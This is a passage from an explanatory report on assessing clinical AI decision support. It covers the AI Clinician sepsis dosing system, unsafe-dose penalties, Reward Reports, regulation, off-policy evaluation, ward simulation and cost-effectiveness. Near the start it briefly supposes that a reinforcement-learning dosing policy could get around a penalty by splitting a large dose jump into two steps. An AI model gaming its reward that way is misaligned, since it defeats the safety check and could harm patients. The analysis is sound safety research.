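The analysis found a serious fault before the software reached a patient, and the modified training removed more than three-quarters of the sudden changes. But the result also shows why requirements should include numerical limits. Jia and colleagues required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and concluded that the modified policy met this requirement, although it still made such changes in nearly three times as many patients as doctors did. If they had set a limit of, say, 4 per cent beforehand, the policy would have failed.

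The 0.75 limit also fails to penalize a jump from the lowest dose band to the highest, which is a change of 0.746. A policy could learn to avoid the penalty by giving a very small dose first and the highest dose four hours later.

### Four unsafe scenarios

The second study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), tested the AI Clinician itself. The team followed AMLAS and worked with some of the system's original designers. There is no agreed best dose in sepsis, so they asked clinicians to describe doses that would clearly be dangerous. This produced four scenarios in which the dose was far too low or far too high. The table shows how often doctors' recorded decisions matched these scenarios. Blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury.

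| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Doctors' unsafe decisions, out of all decisions for such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, with signs of too much fluid | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

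Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, in addition to the original reward for survival at 90 days. Of 984,269 decision points in the records, they counted these unsafe choices:

| | Unsafe choices | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

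The retrained system made 12 per cent fewer unsafe choices than doctors did, but some of the doctors' choices labelled unsafe were probably right, so the system would not necessarily be 12 per cent safer. Nearly three-quarters of those choices were to leave low blood pressure untreated. This was more common in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so doctors may have decided to watch and wait. The records also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. A patient with a certain kind of brain bleed may need unusually high blood pressure, which would count as a mistake under the second scenario. Festor and colleagues acknowledge these problems and did not test whether patients did worse after decisions labelled unsafe.

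The penalty also had a modest effect. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original system's 20,079 unsafe choices, or about 6 per cent. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a post by two of the researchers, explains that Jia noticed, while applying AMLAS, that the AI Clinician had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The penalty did not add any. A fixed rule against recommending these doses would prevent the 18,929 remaining unsafe choices, but it would also withhold the doses from the few patients who need them.

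### Why 99.5 and 90 are not comparable

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of each policy from past records. The original system scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. At first sight, the safer system gave up 9.5 points of survival benefit. But the original's score counts only survival, while the retrained system's score also subtracts the new penalties. If N is the average number of unsafe choices per patient, and we ignore the discount for later rewards, then

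score with penalties = score for survival − 30N

The retrained system's survival score is therefore 90 + 30N. If N is zero, the score is 90 and the extra safety lowered it by 9.5 points; if N is 0.32, the score is 99.5 and the extra safety did not lower it. At the retrained system's rate of 1.92 per cent, a patient with 18 decisions (three days of treatment) would have about 0.35 unsafe choices, so the penalties alone could explain the whole gap. The researchers could settle the question by scoring both policies with both rewards.

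The scores are also poor forecasts of survival. Survival scores +100 and death −100, so a score of 99.5 would mean that 99.75 per cent of patients survive, and the doctors' score of 0 would mean that only half do. Habli and colleagues put the actual death rate of such patients at about 20 per cent by day 90. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance. That may be true, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

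The size of the penalty is also a value judgement, because setting it at 30 points makes one unsafe choice count as about a seventh as bad as a death. Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the policy's behaviour. They did not derive the number from the harm an unsafe dose causes.

### Costs to other people

All four scenarios concern harm to the patient receiving the drug, as do the further hazards Festor and colleagues suggest, such as giving fluid to someone with heart failure. Jia and colleagues list a nurse's heavy workload as a possible cause of a missed dose, but not as a possible effect of the software. Their team had two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers, but no nurse, although a nurse gives every dose in their pathway.

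The procedure at the start of this section brings out costs that neither study lists:

| Step in the pathway | What could happen | Who bears the cost | Requirement or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checks the recommendation | Right but acted on for everyone: each patient needs a second decision every four hours | The doctor's other patients | Measure minutes per check |
| Nurse changes the dose | Right but acted on for everyone: more patients have infusions to watch and adjust | The nurse's other patients | Set a limit on dose changes per nurse per shift |
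| Nurse changes the dose | Late: a new recommendation arrives just after the nurse has adjusted the pump | The nurse's other patients | Recommendations must arrive before the dose is due for review |
| Patient stays in intensive care | Wrong: too much fluid leads to a longer stay | People waiting for a bed | Measure total hours in intensive care |
| Patient goes home | Right but acted on for everyone: more people survive with lasting disabilities | Relatives | Follow up relatives' hours of care |

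Recording a cost in this table lets the hospital plan for it, even if it is not a reason to change the dose. Nobody would let a patient die to spare relatives the work of caring for them, but the hospital can plan for that work, for example by arranging more help at home.

Some of these costs are easy to estimate roughly. If a unit has 20 patients with sepsis and each check takes two minutes (both invented figures), six checks per patient per day take four hours of doctors' time a day. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a doctor who works out the dose independently gets little help from the software, but one who accepts its advice without thinking provides no safeguard against its errors. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors therefore has to pay for the time they spend checking.

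The burden on nurses may be larger. If the shares of time on vasopressors in Jia and colleagues' records applied to the same 20 patients, doctors would have three of them on the drugs at any moment, the original policy between seven and eight, and the modified policy about five. Each infusion needs close watching, and in many hospitals a patient on vasopressors has to stay in intensive care. Even if every dose were right for the patient, the unit would need more nurses and beds or other patients would get less care. The AI Clinician might also increase the demand for nurses and beds, since its retrained version recommends low doses of vasopressor more often than the original did.

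Jia and colleagues could have estimated part of this burden without new data. They already compared each recommended dose with the previous one to find sudden jumps, and the same comparison would give the total number of dose changes per patient, a reasonable measure of nursing work. They had no reason to count the changes because nobody had written a requirement about nursing work.

No hazard analysis will find every harm. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths at two hospitals in the kidney-alert trial even after seeing all the results, so a team could hardly have predicted them before the trial. But asking who the alert might harm would have challenged the assumption that it posed minimal risk, and might have led the researchers to monitor each hospital for harm from the start.

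### Reward Reports

A hazard analysis done once goes out of date as the system and the hospital change. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), introduced the Reward Report, a form of documentation meant to be revised throughout a system's use. Reward Reports build on the model card, which describes a trained model, and the datasheet, which describes a dataset. A Reward Report describes what the system is designed to maximise, and work on it begins before the system is built.

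Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) give the full template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. It has six sections:

- system details, such as who runs the system and for how long;
- optimisation intent, meaning the goal and how the designers measure it;
- institutional interface, which covers the people and organisations affected and how they can contest a decision;
- implementation, including how the designers built the reward and scaled its parts;
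- evaluation before and after launch;
- system maintenance, which sets out when to revise the report and keeps a log of changes.

The section on optimisation intent is the most useful for finding omitted costs. Designers have to state the goal, how far ahead the system plans, which measurements are in the reward and why they chose them. They then list "oversight metrics", measurements that matter but are not in the reward, and explain why they left them out and why someone should still watch them. Designers can still choose not to consider the interests of some affected parties, but the next section requires them to record which ones.

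The following entries are suggestions for a report on the AI Clinician, since the template's published examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, but no health system.

| Question | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What does the reward count? | Survival at 90 days, minus 30 points for each unsafe dose |
| What matters but is not in the reward? | Limb injuries, dose changes per nurse, hours in intensive care |
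| Whose interests are out of scope? | Patients waiting for a bed, relatives |
| What would trigger a revision? | Dose changes per nurse rise by 10 per cent, or the nurses ask for a review |

Gilbert and colleagues argue that designers must revise the report after launch because a system can change the setting it works in. They call this exogenous feedback. For example, a successful alert can change the records that developers later use to retrain it. Designers cannot list every such change in advance, so they set a date for the report's next revision and name events that would bring it forward, such as a measurement passing a safety limit. In a change log, they record what they expected, what happened and what they did about it.

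The weakness of a Reward Report is that nothing happens automatically when an entry looks bad. A hospital can record that waiting patients are out of scope and do nothing more. The report is a stronger safeguard when the people listed as affected can demand a revision, which the template allows but does not require.

### What law and standards require

In England, two NHS standards cover clinical risk from health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that complying with them requires a safety case. The standards count harm to any patient, not only the one the software is advising on, so harm from a delayed scan for someone in another ward can count. A burden on a nurse or relative counts only if it leads to patient harm. Jia and colleagues also note that the standards assume conventionally programmed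 software and fit machine learning poorly.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not limit these to risks to the system's users or the patients it assesses. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the technical information it supplies. A provider might argue that a shortage of intensive-care beds is the hospital's problem, even if the system's alerts make the shortage worse.

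Article 27 separately requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. The assessment must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm each could suffer. This is close to the second and fourth steps of the procedure above, and it clearly includes third parties. The requirement covers uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, but not a dosing program that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

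Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with patient data or other medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. None of these conditions concerns the effect on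 other patients, so a program that meets all four is exempt no matter how much nursing time it takes up.

For software that does count as a device, manufacturers commonly follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that the FDA recognises. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so it covers harm to other patients, staff and relatives. But the standard leaves the manufacturer to identify the hazards, and a manufacturer that studies only the flagged patient may miss hazards to other people. A wider search could include the delays that triage software causes for patients whose scans it does not flag, which FDA researchers have modelled.

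## Estimating omitted costs by simulation, silent running and trials

A hazard analysis lists possible harms but gives only rough guesses at their size. Other methods can estimate the size of these harms before a system goes live. The cheapest methods use records the hospital already has, and the most expensive randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the system. But even a large trial can miss a burden on nurses if it counts only deaths, while counting alerts for a month would show it.

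### Scoring a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates from past records how a policy that was never used would have performed. Its most common form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would have. If h is the doctors' practice and π is the new policy, a patient's weight is

w = π(a₁ | s₁)/h(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/h(a₂ | s₂) × …

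with one factor for each decision. Here h(a | s) is the probability that doctors chose action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose it. The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the reward calculated from the patient's record.

In this invented example, 1,000 patients each had two decisions. Doctors chose a high dose 20 per cent of the time, while the new policy always chooses it. A patient who got the high dose both times has a weight of 1/0.2 × 1/0.2, or 25, and everyone else has a weight of zero. About 40 patients remain, each counted as 25 patients. If 34 of them survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

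*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* explains that the number of patients whose treatment matches a policy shrinks with each decision. A policy that agrees with doctors on 80 per cent of decisions will agree on all 13 decisions in a stay for about one patient in 18.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested a learned policy on the records of 3,855 patients with sepsis. On average, doctors had treated only 25 of them exactly as the policy advised. Those 25 spent an average of about 15 hours in intensive care, compared with about 52 for all patients, so they are poor evidence about long and difficult stays. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

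The matching patients can also be healthier than the rest. One version of the method rated never giving fluids or vasopressors as the best policy, because the only matching patients were those well enough to need neither. The AI Clinician's designers also relied on importance sampling. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they accept that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ.

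More records help only if doctors treated some of the extra patients as the policy would. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of that number, or about 94. Effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight, and is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate.

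A policy is easier to evaluate when it stays close to what doctors do. The system in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* gives advice only where there seem to be several reasonable treatments for similar patients. Its effective sample size was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose doses that doctors might give, and a second program chooses among them by predicted outcome. But a policy that stays close to current practice is unlikely to find a treatment much better than those doctors already use.

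Another option is to fill in the missing matches with a model of how patients respond to treatment. Gottesman and colleagues tested this and estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. Their reward was +100 for survival, discounted by 5 per cent for each block, so a patient who survives a stay of average length scores only about 51. The estimate is therefore believable only if patients also recovered far sooner.

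Rhee found a less obvious error in the reward, which depended mainly on patients' disability three months after the stroke. That disability reflects how severe the stroke was as well as how well treatment worked. A model-based estimate put the learned policy ahead of the doctors, with a P value of 0.0002. When Rhee removed the part of the reward that patients' condition on arrival could predict, the gain fell by three-quarters and could easily have been due to chance. Rhee estimates that this correction may also hide about a quarter of any real benefit.

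### Which omitted costs do the records contain?

The reward R in the calculation can be any outcome in the patient's record. Instead of survival, a hospital could use hours in intensive care or new cases of irregular heartbeat to estimate side effects that the policy's designers left out. It cannot estimate effects missing from the record, such as an injured finger that nobody noted or a daughter's unpaid care.

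Costs to other patients can't be estimated from past cases for a different reason. Suppose a hospital wants to know how ten patients sharing a ward would fare if the policy treated all of them. It would need past cases in which doctors made the choices the policy would have made for all ten at once. If each patient has a one in 18 chance of matching, and the matches are independent, the chance that all ten match is less than one in a trillion.

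The method also assumes that doctors would always follow the policy. It cannot estimate how long they would spend checking each recommendation.

### Simulating a ward and its staff

A discrete-event simulation represents activity on a ward as a series of events, such as a patient arriving, an alert firing or an examination ending. It moves from one event to the next and tracks which staff and beds are busy. An agent-based simulation gives each patient and member of staff their own rules of behaviour, which is useful when the result depends on how they interact.

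In this invented example, a nurse takes ten minutes over each task and answers alerts before other requests.

| Time | Event | Without the alert system | With the alert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Patient A asks for pain relief | Nurse goes to A | Nurse goes to A |
| 10:04 | Software flags patient B | No alert | B waits |
| 10:06 | Patient C asks for pain relief | C waits | C waits |
| 10:10 | Nurse finishes with A | Nurse goes to C | Nurse goes to B |
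| 10:20 | Nurse finishes the next task | Nurse is free | Nurse goes to C |

Patient C waits 4 minutes without the system and 14 minutes with it. A real study would repeat this comparison over thousands of simulated shifts with random arrival times. Unlike the queueing formulas for scans, the simulation can include a night shift with fewer nurses or a patient who gets worse while waiting.

Dorosan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, set out a plan to review studies that simulate decision support software in this way. They note that a program may correctly identify a patient at risk when nobody is free to treat them, a failure that accuracy measures do not capture. Their 2023 search of eight databases found only 21 eligible studies. The true number is higher because they excluded commercial systems whose development is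 secret.

In 2023, Stanford University researchers published APLUS, a free program for such simulations. The user describes the steps that follow a prediction, the number of patients staff can handle at each step and the value of each outcome. APLUS simulates patients moving through those steps to estimate how much good the prediction would do. The researchers first applied it to screening for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs.

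Stanford's hospitals use simulations like these in their usefulness assessments, alongside an ethical review and a financial forecast. In 2024, the assessment team reported on six proposed systems, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. Such an assessment can stop a project that looks good on accuracy alone. For example, if a team can visit only ten patients a day, a model that finds 50 suitable patients instead of 40 may do no extra good.

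Simulating a limit on staff time shows which flagged patients would go without help. The simulation must also include the team's other work, as the example above does with patient C, to show who else would lose out. Its builder must assume how long each task takes and how much harm a delay does. A hospital can vary these assumptions to find which ones would change its decision, then focus on measuring those.

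### Doctors facing unsafe advice

Researchers who build a computer simulation have to assume how doctors respond to advice, but they can also watch doctors respond in a mock intensive-care unit. In one such experiment, 38 intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose a dose, saw what they believed was an AI recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerously high or low.

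| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would have stopped the treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |

Doctors stopped the unsafe treatment or asked for another opinion in 92 per cent of cases. About six of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead. Eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked at the advice for longer when it was unsafe, but spent no longer on the explanation that came with it.

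These figures may be too favourable. A third of the recommendations were dangerous, so the doctors had good reason to stay alert, whereas a doctor who gets one dangerous recommendation a month may not notice it. These doctors also had only one patient to think about at a time.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much of senior doctors' time unsafe recommendations would take from other patients. Doctors wanted another opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice, so 100 unsafe recommendations would lead to about 17 more requests. If each request takes a senior doctor ten minutes (an assumed figure), the extra requests would take nearly three hours.

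### Silent running

In silent running, the system works on live data, but nobody who could act on its output sees it. Patients receive their usual care, so the risk is low. SCREEN, the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, began with silent running.

Silent running mainly produces a count of alerts. A hospital can get a rough count more cheaply by running the software on old records, but those records may contain corrected values or give the wrong time for a test result. Silent running uses the data as they arrive, with some results late or missing.

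Suppose a month of silent running on one ward produces 360 alerts, or 12 a day. At ten minutes each, they would take two hours a day, which may be acceptable if they are spread out. But if four usually come between seven and eight in the morning, when blood results arrive and the night shift hands over, they would take 40 minutes of a nurse's time in the busiest hour. The hospital could also look up how many nurses were on duty at the time of each alert and which other patients were waiting for a nurse.

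Silent running cannot show what staff would do with the alerts. The ten minutes are a guess until nurses have to respond to real alerts, and some might ignore them. Their responses would also change the number of alerts. Early treatment might stop a patient from triggering any more, while extra blood tests might set off new ones. A hospital can time nurses as they review a sample of old alerts, but they will probably be less hurried than on a ward.

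The same months provide a baseline for later comparisons. The hospital learns what happens to flagged patients before the system influences care, and how quickly staff respond to existing alerts.

### Direct effects and spillovers

Only a trial on real patients can show how a system changes their outcomes, and an ordinary trial can mismeasure that change. Suppose doctors use a tool for a share g of the patients on a ward. Let Y(1, g) be the death rate among those patients, Y(0, g) the death rate among the others, and Y(0, 0) the death rate on a ward without the tool. The statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran published similar definitions in 2008.

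In this invented case, 5.0 per cent of patients on wards without the tool die. On wards with the tool, half the patients are assisted. Of these, 4.8 per cent die, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other half.

| Effect on the death rate | Definition | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Y(1, g) − Y(0, g) | 4.8 − 5.3 = −0.5 |
| Spillover on unassisted patients | Y(0, g) − Y(0, 0) | 5.3 − 5.0 = +0.3 |
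| Total effect on assisted patients | Y(1, g) − Y(0, 0) | 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2 |
| Overall effect on the ward | Average with the tool − Y(0, 0) | 5.05 − 5.0 = +0.05 |

In a trial that randomises individual patients on wards with the tool, 4.8 per cent of assisted patients die, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others, so the tool appears to reduce mortality by 0.5 percentage points. Only 0.2 points of this difference come from better care for the assisted patients. The other 0.3 come from harm to the comparison group, perhaps because nurses have less time for them. Among 10,000 patients on these wards, split equally between the two groups, 240 assisted patients and 265 others die, which is five more deaths than the 500 expected without the tool.

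The overall effect is

g × direct effect + spillover = 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.3 = +0.05

A larger trial of the same design would estimate the 0.5 more precisely but would still miss the 0.3, because it would include no patients from wards without the tool.

The trial also does not show what would happen if the tool assisted every patient. The spillover might disappear, because there would be no unassisted patients to neglect. But if it comes from a shortage of nursing time that affects all patients, it could double. The death rate would then be 5.0 + 0.6 − 0.5, or 5.1 per cent.

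### Randomising wards or hospitals

A cluster trial randomises groups of patients, such as wards, instead of individuals. In the invented case, it would compare wards with the tool, which average 5.05 per cent, to wards without it, which average 5.0 per cent. The researchers have to count every patient on each ward, including those the tool never assessed, or they will miss part of the spillover.

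Researchers need to randomise whole hospitals when wards share a response team or intensive-care beds. To measure the direct effect and the spillover separately, they can randomise in two stages. They first randomly assign each ward to use the tool for none, half or all of its patients, then randomly choose which patients get it in the wards assigned to half.

The price is a much larger trial. Patients on the same ward share staff and tend to have similar illnesses, so each additional patient from a ward adds less information than one from a new ward. Compared with a trial of individuals, the number of patients grows by a factor of

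1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike outcomes are within a ward.

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in mortality from 5.0 to 4.5 per cent, at the usual significance level and power. If they could randomise individuals without spillover, they would need about 28,000 patients in each group. If they instead randomise wards of 500 patients, and ρ = 0.01 (an invented but modest figure), they need six times as many patients, or 340 wards in each group. Following each ward for longer helps little, because 500 patients from one ward provide as much information as 83 independent patients, 1,000 provide as much as 91, and the equivalent never exceeds 100.

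Even this trial could not detect the example's true rise of 0.05 percentage points. Detecting a rise that small would take about three million patients in each group, before any allowance for wards. But this trial's margin of error would be about 0.35 points either way, small enough to show that the 0.5-point gain in the patient-level trial was not a gain for the ward as a whole.

A smaller trial can detect the spillover by measuring how long patients wait for pain relief. If the tool takes up nurses' time, the average wait should rise on wards that use it. Researchers can detect this with far fewer wards than they would need to detect an effect on deaths, because deaths are rare and every patient who asks for pain relief waits for it.

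### Switching wards over one group at a time

In a stepped-wedge trial, the design SCREEN used, every ward starts without the system and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. This suits a hospital that eventually wants the system in every ward but cannot train all the staff at once. Each ward also serves as its own comparison, which can reduce the number of wards needed.

More wards have the system later in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can be mistaken for an effect of the system. In this invented example, the system has no effect, but better treatment lowers mortality by 0.3 points in each period. The figures in bold come from wards with the system.

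| Death rate (%) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards that switch first | 5.0 | **4.7** | **4.4** | **4.1** |
| Wards that switch second | 5.0 | 4.7 | **4.4** | **4.1** |
| Wards that switch last | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | **4.1** |

The average is 4.8 per cent without the system and 4.3 per cent with it, so the system appears to bring a gain of 0.5 points although it has no effect. Comparing wards within the same period removes the error here, but this is possible only in periods 2 and 3. In a real trial, analysts also have to assume that conditions changed in the same way on every ward, which COVID-19 made doubtful in SCREEN.

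A cluster trial avoids this problem if half the wards have the system throughout and the other half never do. So does a cluster-crossover trial like the vasopressin trial described earlier, in which hospitals alternate between two practices. But alternating works only if the effects of each practice end when the practice does. Resistant bacteria from a month of heavy antibiotic use would still be on the ward the next month, and would be counted against the wrong practice.

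### Cost per quality-adjusted life-year

An economic evaluation puts health and money on the same scale. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Two years at a score of 0.7 make 1.4 QALYs. The cost per QALY of a new system is

(cost with the system − cost without it) / (QALYs with the system − QALYs without it)

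and the system is cost-effective if this is below a threshold, such as £20,000 in many UK evaluations.

An evaluation's result depends on whose costs it includes. In an invented example, a tool lets a hospital discharge patients earlier, and relatives provide care that nurses used to give.

| Per patient | Hospital perspective | Societal perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Software | £100 | £100 |
| Hospital care avoided | −£300 | −£300 |
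| Relatives' unpaid care | Not counted | £450 |
| Net cost | −£200 | £250 |
| QALYs gained | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cost per QALY | None, because the tool saves money | £25,000 |

The hospital would buy the tool, but at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY society would be better off without it. A societal perspective is the right one for finding externalities, but it does not automatically include spillovers. If an analyst values ten minutes of a nurse's time at her wage, the cost is a few pounds. On a crowded night, the other patients may lose more than that in health, and the QALY total should include their loss.

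### A Korean study of mortality prediction

In *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) evaluated software that warns staff when an intensive-care patient is at high risk of dying within six hours. They simulated a group of Korean adults from the age of 19 until death, with the software in use whenever one of them entered intensive care. The software cost 8.37 million won (about $6,200) per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, below the Korean cost-effectiveness threshold of 40 million won. The average gain was only 0.000074 QALYs per person, or about 39 minutes of healthy life, because few people are in intensive care at any time.

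The health gain is an assumption, because no trial has tested whether this software saves lives. It identifies 55.1 per cent of the patients who need attention, and Lee and colleagues assumed that their risk of death would fall by 15 per cent. The death rate in intensive care is then multiplied by

0.551 × 0.85 + 0.449 = 0.917

The 15 per cent figure is based on studies of specialist doctors and remote monitoring teams in intensive care. These doctors and teams provide extra expert care, whereas an alert only prompts busy staff to provide it.

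Lee and colleagues varied each assumption and found that the share of patients identified mattered most. But they varied that share from 34 to 77 per cent, and the reduction in deaths only from 11 to 17 per cent. A separate test with a 5 per cent reduction also gave a favourable result. The software remained cost-effective up to a price of 6.53 million won per admission, more than five times the assumed price of 1.2 million. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the effect on deaths, the software needs to cut deaths among identified patients by about 3 per cent to be worth the assumed price, an effect that a trial would struggle to distinguish from zero.

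The model gave false alarms no separate cost, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may underestimate costs where alarms create extra work or tests. As a rough check, the difference between 6.53 and 1.2 million won is 5.33 million won, worth 0.13 QALYs at the Korean threshold. Other patients would therefore have to lose about seven weeks of healthy life in total per monitored admission to cancel the estimated benefit. That seems unlikely if the alert saves as many lives as the model assumes. If it saves none, it is a bad purchase even before counting any loss to other patients.

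The study takes the perspective of the health insurer, so it omits the burden on relatives and some of the hospital's costs. The developer, AITRICS, supplied the assumed price, and some of its staff co-wrote the study. Lee and colleagues state that the company did not control the analysis. They present the result as an estimate of potential value and call for studies of the software in use.

### Screening software that is too expensive when free

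If a program harms patients enough, a low price cannot make up for it. In UK breast screening, two people read each scan. Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*, simulated replacing one of the two readers with a program called Mia. In their main analysis, Mia was about as good as the human reader, and the two options had nearly equal costs and health outcomes.

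In another scenario, based on preliminary results, the program missed more cancers and raised more false alarms than two human readers. It would then not be cost-effective even if the software were free, because it would save only £21 per woman over her lifetime, while the loss of health would be worth about £29 at £20,000 per QALY. This finding does not apply to Mia's expected performance.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) drew on later evidence from a Swedish trial of a different program to compare three ways of using the same software.

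| Use of the software | Change in cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces both human readers | −£160 | +0.00009 |
| Replaces one human reader | −£31 | +0.00019 |
| Added to two human readers | +£73 | +0.00023 |

Adding the software to two human readers gives the largest health gain but costs more than £317,000 per QALY. Replacing both readers looks best mainly because it saves money. Its effect on health is uncertain, with an interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094.

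In *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, Baser (2026) concludes from the 2023 scenario that the care patients receive after a test often matters more than the price of the software. Baser also notes that only 19 economic evaluations of AI in health care appeared between 2020 and 2024, while the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026. Most hospitals therefore have no published evaluation of the product they are considering.

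Omitted effects can also be benefits. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues note that their model leaves out the wider relief the software could give an understaffed service. If radiologists used the time it saved to read other patients' scans sooner, those patients would benefit without having used the software.

### Matching the method to the cost

Simulation is the only practical way to estimate some costs before launch because measuring them would be too expensive. A simulation can show that a cost is likely under stated assumptions but cannot confirm it, so a hospital that relies on one should measure the cost once the system is in use.

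| Omitted cost | Cheapest method able to detect it | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects that patients' records include | Off-policy evaluation | Enough past patients whose treatment matches the policy |
| Side effects that records leave out, such as injured fingers | Trial that randomises patients | Staff who check every patient for the injury |
| Harm from unsafe advice that doctors accept | Mock intensive-care unit | Unsafe advice about as rare as in practice |
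| Staff time spent on alerts | Silent running | A realistic estimate of minutes per alert |
| Longer waits for scans, staff or beds | Discrete-event simulation | Local figures for arrivals, staffing and length of stay |
| Worse outcomes for other patients on the ward | Trial that randomises wards | Outcomes for every patient on each ward |
| Resistant infections in other patients | Trial that randomises hospitals | Tests for resistance and follow-up after discharge |
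| Records that mislead a retrained model | Simulation of use and retraining | Plausible figures for how often doctors act and how well treatment works |
| Doctors' loss of skill | Trial that randomises the order of periods with and without the software | Unaided performance in each period |
| Users' fatigue with prompts | Trial that randomises users to different schedules | Data on everyone who started, including those who quit |
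| Relatives' unpaid care | Survey of relatives within a trial | Follow-up at home and a value for each hour of care |
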